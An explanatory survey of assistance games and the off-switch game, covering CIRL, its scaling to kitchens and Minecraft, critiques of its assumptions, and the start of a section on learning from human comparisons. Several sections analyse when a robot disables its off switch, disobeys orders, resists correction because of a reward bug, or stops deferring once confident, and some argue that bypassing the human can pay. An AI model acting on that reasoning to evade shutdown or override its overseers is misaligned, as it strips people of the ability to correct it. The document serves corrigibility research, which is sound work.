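The person and the robot receive the same reward, so teaching and learning don't have to be programmed in. Both receive more reward when the robot knows more about $\theta$, so the person gains by making her preferences clear and the robot gains by paying attention. Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own, while the only obstacle in CIRL is the robot's lack of information. Fern and colleagues published a related model in 2014, in which an assistant has to guess a person's goal, but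 they treated the person as part of the environment, so she had no incentive to teach.

### Reducing two players to one

Games in which two cooperating players each know something the other doesn't are very hard to solve, because each player must act without knowing what the other has seen, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. The general problem, a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time.

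CIRL is easier because the only private information is $\theta$, which the person learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "fill the kettle if you want tea, and open the tin if you want coffee". The coordinator then watches what she does and updates its beliefs about $\theta$. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, so a kitchen with 100 states and five possible preferences has 500. The best robot policy therefore needs only the current state and the robot's current belief about $\theta$, not the whole history.

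The reduction assumes that the two players can agree on policies before the person learns $\theta$. If several pairs of policies are equally good, each player has to know which pair the other is using, or opening the tin could mean one thing to her and another to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to future work. They wrote that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", though the solution might help to train people to be better teachers.

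### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example shows that a person shouldn't always do what she likes best. She and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She moves first and makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

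In the last phase of such a game, the robot should act as if $\theta$ were equal to the average of its belief. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, and 90 staples are worth $90(1-\theta)$, so the robot should make 50 of each only if that average is between 4/9 and 5/9.

Suppose the robot assumes the person is an expert, meaning someone who takes the best immediate reward. An expert makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5 and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. After seeing two staples, the robot believes $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. After seeing one of each, it makes 50 of each.

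Now let $\theta$ be 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she makes the expert choice, the total is

$$2 \times 0.51 + 90 \times 0.51 = 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92.$$

If she makes one of each, the total is

$$1 + 50 = 51.$$

She gives up 0.02 on her own move and gets back 4.10 on the robot's. In general, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each to 51, so one of each is better when

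$$92(1-\theta) < 51, \quad \text{that is, when } \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips above $51/92$. The robot has no reason to change its replies, because two staples now suggest an average of about 0.22 and one of each still suggests 0.5. The two policies therefore form an equilibrium in which the person deliberately departs from expert behaviour.

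Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that such games exist. In this one, teaching raises the expected total over all values of $\theta$ from 69 to just 69.3 or so, because it helps only the people who are nearly indifferent. But they also concluded that, however small the gain, designers who assume expert demonstrations should expect experienced users to violate the assumption, since those users will be trying to make the robot learn faster.

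### Simulated lessons on a grid

Finding the best lesson by checking every possibility works for office supplies but not for much else. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, with $\theta$ as the weights. Their method picks the demonstration $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta \,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2,$$

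where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the route, $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with preferences $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the teacher cares about being understood.

They tested this on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. During the first half of each game, a simulated person steers it. Then the robot starts again from a random place and has to reach high reward on its own, using a standard IRL algorithm to interpret what it saw. In one example, the grid had two good areas. The expert demonstration went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration visited both areas.

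The full experiment used either 3 or 10 features and tested each kind of demonstration on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. The other two measured the distance between the true and inferred preferences, one by comparing the routes they would lead to and the other by comparing the reward values themselves. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, with $F$ above 962 and $p < 0.0001$ each time, so the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, because the teacher was a program that knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running.

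A follow-up varied how rational the robot expects the person to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching her. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different preferences would lead to the same route, and she can't signal which one is hers. Regret was lowest between these extremes, so a robot that allows for some mistakes is easier to teach.

### Solving larger games

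The POMDP in the reduction has few hidden states but many actions, because at each step the coordinator chooses a rule that gives the person an action for every possible $\theta$. The number of actions is $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a kitchen where a person and a robot cook a meal and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three actions (add one or the other, or wait), so with six possible recipes the coordinator has $3^6 \times 3 = 2187$ actions.

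Most of those rules are foolish, and the planner doesn't have to consider them. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to anything the person does, and the person knows $\theta$. The planner can therefore calculate her best action directly and search over only the robot's three actions. Malik and colleagues proved that this method still finds an optimal plan. With three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs still took less than half a second.

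In the solutions they found, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing on her first turn, because any ingredient she added might confuse the robot. The robot infers from her waiting that she doesn't want soup. The pair always cooked the right meal, while a robot using IRL with a person who ignored it got the meal wrong up to half the time.

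These kitchens were still tiny compared with real tasks. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps somebody build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

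With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. Even the best of several improved versions built only about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, to make the signal clearer. They warned that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself, an incentive that a shared reward removes.

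In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a separate search procedure, like the one in the Go program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158. Real players rated it 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert.

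Laidlaw and colleagues presented assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements. But they didn't run a full RLHF baseline, because it is hard to judge a single move in Minecraft out of context. They left language models for future work, proposing that one model play a user with a task in mind and another judge whether the assistant completed it. They also solved only the robot's half of the game, by training the best assistant for a fixed model of the person. This makes the person part of the environment again, as in the 2014 model.

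Two papers from July 2026 deal with the half that was left out. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn to coordinate without a joint plan, while preferences can change from round to round. Over time, their average reward reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This problem is close to the one that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had postponed, but the assistant sees the reward after each round, which the 2016 robot doesn't, and the person has to run a planning algorithm over her own past preferences, which few people will do.

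The other paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), takes the view that assistance games are generally still too hard to solve while a robot is working. It identifies a class of these games in which a person's first informative action reveals what she wants, so a short calculation gives the exact solution.

### Whether a person knows what she wants

In a CIRL game the person observes $\theta$ completely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that favours learning rewards from user feedback, objects that someone who could observe her own reward function could write it down for the robot. People are usually unaware of many of their preferences, which is a large part of why alignment is hard. The agenda credits CIRL with the insights that an agent can optimise a reward it doesn't see and that communicating a user's intentions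 efficiently is a central problem.

It also objects that CIRL only replaces the task of specifying a reward function with that of specifying $P_0$, the prior over reward functions. The choice of prior matters because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. In the office-supplies game, no value of $\theta$ represents a person who wants neither paperclips nor staples, so the robot will make at least 90 objects whatever she does.

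*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) partly answered the first objection by modelling a person who is still learning what she likes. In each round she asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and only she experiences the result. If she already knows her preferences and makes occasional mistakes, the robot can give her whatever she has asked for most often, and it will soon be right. If she is still learning, the same robot can fail permanently. For example, she may try a new desk arrangement on a bad day and go back to the old one, and the robot will then keep giving her the old one even if the new one would suit her better.

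To allow for the fact that the person is still learning what she likes, the robot makes her try each option now and then, and otherwise gives her the one she asks for most. This works if she most often asks for whatever has done best so far. Chan and colleagues also found that a person who learns better on her own isn't always easier to help. Suppose each try of an option either pleases her or doesn't. Someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one does poorly alone, but her requests reveal every result, so a robot can do as well as if it saw the results directly. This requires the robot to have a correct model of how she chooses.

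*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a deeper objection. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If he is right, a person may have no true utility function for the robot to learn. The robot's uncertainty about $\theta$ covers which utility function she has but not whether she has one, and adding more possible values of $\theta$ doesn't help, because each of them still ranks every outcome. The objection is weaker for a task like building a house in Minecraft than for a choice between a career and a family.

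Even clear preferences cause problems when a robot acts for many people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues considered this case in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). One person who shares her reward with the robot has no reason to mislead it, but a member of a group may exaggerate to get a larger share. Fickinger and colleagues studied games in which people have to demonstrate their preferences by making real choices, so that they lose something by lying, and asked how far that loss reduces the incentive to mislead.

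### Whether the robot knows how she behaves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted robots to expect teaching, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) added models of the person from cognitive science. But a robot that expects to be taught may read too much into what an ordinary person does. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who doesn't mind either way may happen to stay on the pavement. A robot that expects teaching will then be too confident that the grass is forbidden, since a teacher would have walked on it to show that it was allowed.

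They proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let $H_0$ be a *literal* person, who just pursues her goal, and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to her. Let $H_1$ be a *pedagogic* person, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the best response to $H_1$. If $U$ is their shared payoff, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1).$$

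The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own person, and the middle step holds because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$. So a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a teaching-minded robot with a literal person on any task.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid where tiles of three colours could each be safe or cost points. Some participants knew that a learner would see their route and that they would share in the learner's winnings. Even for these participants, the literal robot guessed the safe colours slightly, though not significantly, more often. Milli and Dragan attributed this to people varying in how much they teach. A model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't necessarily make the robot better at inferring what they wanted. They concluded that learning an objective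 may only replace the problem of specifying it with the equally hard problem of specifying the human. The kitchen results of Malik and colleagues are consistent with this. When the simulated person taught, the pair cooked the right meal more than 90% of the time, but when she didn't, they did so about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she wasn't.

One reply is to learn the model of the person from data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with real Minecraft players, who had finished 42% of a house after five minutes. Models that maximised reward had finished about 96%, and models that only imitated people had finished less than 20%. A combination of imitation and planning reached 44%, and generally produced the best assistants. It needed only 18 recorded games by five people, but it only models how people build houses, so other tasks would need their own models.

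Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's reply is that expecting lessons makes a robot easier to steer, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. For an L-shape, the next block can go on top or at the side. For the other shape it has to go at the side. Suppose she wants the other shape and puts a block at the side. If the robot's prior belief in that shape was $b$, a literal robot's belief rises to at most

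$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

because someone who wanted the L would have made the same move half the time. If $b$ is below 1/3, this is less than 1/2, and the robot finishes the L whatever she does. A robot that expects her to signal takes the side block as a sign of the other shape, since she could have shown that she wanted the L by building upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the second robot corrigible, in the sense that she can always steer it to her goal. This doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's theorem, which compares payoffs when the robot's assumption is wrong, but it does show that literal robots have a serious failure of their own.

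*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids the argument about inference with an assistant that acts to increase the effect of the person's actions on what happens, without estimating $\theta$. The method beat earlier ones on synthetic tests and scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It makes fewer assumptions about what the person wants, but it still has to estimate how much influence she has.

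## A game about whether a robot lets itself be switched off (IJCAI 2017)

At IJCAI in August 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues moved from how a robot learns what a person wants to whether it will let that person switch it off. Some people had argued that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself. Omohundro had argued that it would have a reason even without such programming, which Russell summarized as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". These arguments were mostly informal, so the group built a model simple enough to solve.

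As in the 2016 game, the robot tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Soares and colleagues had at best made an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. A robot that is unsure of its objective can instead have a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can treat the person reaching for the switch as evidence that it is about to make a mistake.

### Act, wait or switch off

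The robot has a proposed action, such as cutting back a hedge, which is worth $U$ to the hedge's owner. She knows $U$, but she can't simply write her preferences down, so the robot has only a probability distribution over $U$. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act straight away without giving her a chance to interfere, for example by disabling the switch. It can tell her its plan and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff.

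| The robot | She presses the switch | She doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | $U$ | $U$ |
| Waits | 0 | $U$ |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the value of waiting minus the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

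Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the hedge shorter, which would make the cut worth +2, and a 40% chance that she likes it as it is, which would make the cut worth −1. If the robot acts, it expects

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, it expects

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 1.2.$$

So $\Delta$ is 0.4, which is exactly the loss that she prevents on average by stopping the bad cuts.

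### A person who never makes mistakes

The first theorem in the paper covers a rational person, meaning one who allows the action whenever $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. For her,

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\bigr\} \ge 0.$$

The first term is the average good the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would do by acting without asking. For the hedge, these are 1.2 and 0.4. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, both terms are above zero and waiting is better than either alternative. This holds even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good.

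Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared this to the standard decision theory result that free information never makes a decision worse on average, since the decision-maker can always ignore it. The human's response tells the robot whether $U$ is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

The incentive is larger when the robot is less certain. If its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, $\Delta$ is about 0.08. Doubling only the standard deviation raises it to about 0.40, while doubling only the mean lowers it to less than 0.01.

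The theorem holds only because her choice depends on $U$. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but the robot has no reason to stay exposed to it. If the robot has a fixed probability $p$ of not being struck, staying exposed is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The same is true if the robot treats the person as a random part of its environment.

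Uncertainty is just as necessary. If the robot is certain that the action is worth $u$, the definition of $\Delta$ reduces to

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} -u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ u\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

The version of the paper posted online swaps these two cases. Neither expression can be positive. If the robot is certain that the cut is worth 2, and she allows it nine times out of ten, waiting is worth 1.8 and acting is worth 2, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. An agent that takes its reward function for granted, as most agents in AI research do, also does better by disabling the switch unless the person never makes a mistake.

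### A person who sometimes makes mistakes

If the owner of the hedge gives the wrong answer a share $e$ of the time, waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 2 + 0.4e \times (-1) = 1.2 - 1.6e.$$

This falls to 0.8 when $e$ is 25%. If the robot expects her to be wrong more often than that, it cuts the hedge without asking.

The threshold also depends on how confident the robot is. If the robot assigns probability $p$ to her wanting a shorter hedge, and $p$ is high enough for cutting to beat doing nothing, the threshold is $(1-p)/(1+p)$. The robot stops waiting once she is wrong more than 2.6% of the time at $p = 0.95$, or more than 0.5% of the time at $p = 0.99$. A confident robot therefore leaves the switch alone only if the person is very reliable.

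People sometimes want a robot that won't let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't show the toddler a big red off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler wouldn't know when to press the switch.

They also considered a person whose mistakes depend on what is at stake, so that

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

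When $\beta$ is near 0, the human almost always decides correctly, and when it is very large, her choice is almost random. In the hedge example with $\beta = 1$, she allows a good cut 88% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. Waiting then has an expected value of about 0.95, which is still better than acting. With $\beta = 2$, she allows 73% of good cuts and 38% of bad ones, and the value of waiting falls to about 0.73, which is worse than acting.

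The paper's second theorem separates the effects of the robot's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. Let the robot's belief about $U$ be normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A standard property of the normal distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)],$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly her probability of approval rises with the value of the action. Subtracting $\max\{\mu, 0\}$ gives

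$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. If $\mu$ is positive, that means switching the robot off, and if $\mu$ is negative, it means letting the robot go ahead.

The first term is what the robot gains because her answer depends on what the action is worth. It is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by the strength of that dependence, so it is small if she answers at random or nearly always gives the same answer. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were unrelated to the action's worth. For a person who never makes mistakes and a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the terms are about 0.24 and 0.16, which again gives a $\Delta$ of 0.08.

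In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) argued that normally distributed beliefs and this particular pattern of mistakes are often unrealistic, and they assumed neither. They modelled an unreliable person as a rational one who acts on her real utility function some of the time and on its opposite the rest of the time. The robot's best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how often she judges correctly in each case.

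The last two matter separately. If she allows a good cut with probability $r^{+}$ and stops a bad one with probability $r^{-}$, waiting is worth

$$1.2\,r^{+} - 0.4\,(1 - r^{-}).$$

If the supervisor allows every cut, waiting for her is worth 0.8, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. But if she stops every bad cut and also more than a third of the good ones, the robot does better to bypass her. This is awkward for safety, because when the stakes are high people usually prefer a supervisor who says no too often to one who says yes too often.

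### The price of deference

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might want to make the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a designer who knows roughly how much customers value an action and expects the robot to get a noisy signal from each one. The designer could program the robot to give that signal less weight than it should. This would strengthen the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot would also make worse use of its information about each customer.

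In the researchers' calculations, customers did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Making the robot more uncertain than that hurt customers more when it had more actions to choose from, because it also had to pick which one to propose. The researchers concluded that it will probably be harder to give an AI an incentive to accept oversight as its decisions become more complex.

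*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) replaced the off-switch game's single decision with a series of orders. That game takes the robot's uncertainty as given, but here the robot has to work out the person's preferences from her orders, some of which are mistakes. A robot that always follows orders can never do better than her own judgement. One that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average, and better unless she always gives the best order. As it learns more, it disobeys more, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

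### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations, with ten possible actions, in which the robot had too many or too few features to describe the person's preferences. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should at first but eventually did as well as possible. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always followed orders.

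A robot can't follow an order that no preferences in its model would explain. Suppose a kitchen robot's model allows for people who like more heat or less heat, but not something in between. If someone asks for the middle setting, the robot disobeys the first time.

Milli and colleagues suggested a way to catch this. A robot that estimates her preferences by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the preferences that make her past orders most probable, should almost always follow her first order. So the robot can obey, say, the first ten orders regardless, then check what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share isn't close to 100%, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With this estimate, the robot also behaves the same even if it is wrong about how error-prone she is. They recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves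 when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a more basic mistake, a bug in the reward function. In his example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot maximises $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot values the risky option at 2 or 54, so it always takes it, whatever the person tells it about $\theta$. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so she loses 50, which reduces her expected payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects a loss whatever she does.

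Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Hard-wiring the robot to obey does help. She can order the safe option and then shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which is worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

But if the faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, it will. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. As Soares and colleagues had found, too large a reward makes even a working robot shut down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain, for example because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

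The theorem fails here because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the person's preferences. A robot that learns from a wrong reward function won't arrive at those beliefs however long it learns. Carey also pointed out that a robot protected against only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has a different kind of error, which limits Milli and colleagues' check for missing features. He thought shutdown should depend on engineers getting one small, checked module right, instead of an entire prior and reward function.

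Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, called this a real problem, but added that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly and that Carey's paper hadn't led researchers to abandon the framework. That is a fair defence of the framework, but a weaker defence of an off switch, which matters most when something else has already gone wrong.

### When the robot has learned enough

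Even with a correct model, the robot's incentive to defer may not last. Yudkowsky objected that uncertainty makes the robot defer only while it can still learn something useful from the person's answer, a problem he called *fully updated deference*. Once the robot has learned all it can about what she wants, she can't resolve any remaining uncertainty, so it has no further reason to wait for her.

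The Astral Codex Ten essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares the approach to telling an AI that its goal is written in an envelope. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips, and stops when somebody says the guess is wrong. This works only while the AI thinks people know more than it does about what is in the envelope.

The robot's incentive to wait can shrink quickly. If it had read the owner's letters and seen photographs of her previous gardens, it might be 99% sure that she wants a shorter hedge. It would then gain only 0.01 by waiting for a perfect answer, and nothing by waiting for someone who is wrong one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their model, the robot's only evidence about her preferences is her response to its proposal. If there were other evidence, they wrote, the robot might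 disable the switch, collect that evidence and then decide for itself.

One reply is that a robot that really knows what the human wants should be free to act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that such a robot should prevent her mistakes, but they also noted that she may know facts about the world that the robot doesn't, in which case the switch is still useful. Carey's example makes this reply less reassuring because it shows that a robot can be confident and wrong. A robot with a bad model also stops deferring as it becomes more confident, and from the outside it may look much like a robot that has learned correctly.

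Freedman and Gleave dropped two other simplifying assumptions, that the robot makes only one decision and that asking has no downside. They showed that the main results depend on the second assumption. If answering the robot's question wastes time that the owner of the hedge values at 0.5, waiting is worth $1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$, so the robot does better to cut without asking. Repeated decisions also weaken the robot's incentive to ask. If the same question comes up every spring, the robot has nothing to gain by asking again after one reliable answer.

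### When the robot knows things that the person doesn't

The owner of the hedge knows exactly what the cut is worth to her, but a person supervising a capable AI may not understand what it is about to do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, gave each side only part of the information.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has some code for the job, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case.

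| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best answers are no if she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and yes if she has version 2.0, where it is worth +2. That gives an average of 1 over the four cases. The pair can do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to

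$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}.$$

So a perfectly rational person and an assistant that shares her goals do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses her.

Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the person observes everything it does. It never needs to defer if the person observes nothing that it doesn't. Between these extremes, even giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect.

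Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the two good combinations. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant could always wait for her decision. With two kinds of code, telling her takes one word. Full communication would be much harder for an AI that works from far more data than a person can read, which is the case that worries most people who write about shutdown.

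The assistant in this example acts in her interest when it bypasses her, because it shares her payoff and both know the rules of the game. But someone who saw only that it had run code without permission couldn't tell whether it was helping. Garber and colleagues therefore warned designers to weigh higher payoffs against preserving the assistant's incentive to defer.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes deference an explicit objective instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The proposed agent has five objectives, ranked in this order: deference, keeping the switch accessible, honesty, having little impact on the world, and its task. No gain in a lower objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. Nayebi claims that this is the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game, including versions in which the agent sees only part of the situation.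 Such an agent wouldn't disable the switch even if it expected the person to make mistakes. However, it would presumably defer to the toddler in the car as well, and engineers would still have to implement all five objectives correctly.

### When the robot reasons differently

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that real AI systems may do neither. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts doesn't hold for some other ways of making decisions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn something, because the evidence might mislead it. Designers might build such agents on purpose, since many people are cautious in this way.

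The robot also cannot be sure that it will always update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in large problems, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. Neth shows elsewhere that an agent with any doubt of this kind sometimes does best to refuse free information.

Neth's other argument would apply even to an ideal reasoner. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, because the line is bad or because she isn't honest with herself, asking is worth

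$$0.9\,(1-\epsilon) \times 45 + 0.1\,\epsilon \times (-5) = 40.5 - 41\,\epsilon,$$

so the robot books without asking once $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a confident robot won't wait for an unreliable person. Neth adds a distinction between learning from Alice and deferring to her. The robot would still be willing to hear her answer, since hearing it is free, but with $\epsilon$ at 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring means giving up the option to ignore her answer, and the theorem about free information doesn't cover giving up options.

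The robot expects to gain very little by ignoring Alice, only 0.32 out of 40 when $\epsilon$ is 2%. Ignoring her does little harm if the robot's prior beliefs about her are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly, and Neth's objection, like the earlier one to CIRL, is that the prior is probably just as hard to get right. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. Neth borrows Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that was confident enough in the plan and slightly doubted people's answers would carry it out without asking.

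Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be safe. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs but may not describe the systems people build, while weak assumptions cover more systems but prove much less.

The gap between the game and real systems is clearest for language models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how language models behave around shutdown. These tests can show whether a particular model interferes with its own shutdown, but they neither confirm nor refute the off-switch theorems because, as Neth notes, nothing in the transformer architecture obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility.

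## Experiments in training agents from human comparisons (NIPS 2017)

The papers on interruption, the cooperative game and the off switch are mostly mathematics with small simulations. At NIPS in December 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues took an experimental approach to the same worry about badly written objectives. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots without giving them a reward function. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the agents learned from those choices.

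One of the paper's examples is a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, but an engineer would have to define one in terms of the robot's sensors. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids the definition but needs someone to demonstrate the task, which is hard if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person comparing clips only has to recognise good behaviour.

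### Three processes at once

Three processes run at the same time during training. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise predicted reward. Software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or says she can't tell. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict her choices, and its output serves as the agent's reward. As the agent improves, she gets new kinds of behaviour to judge.

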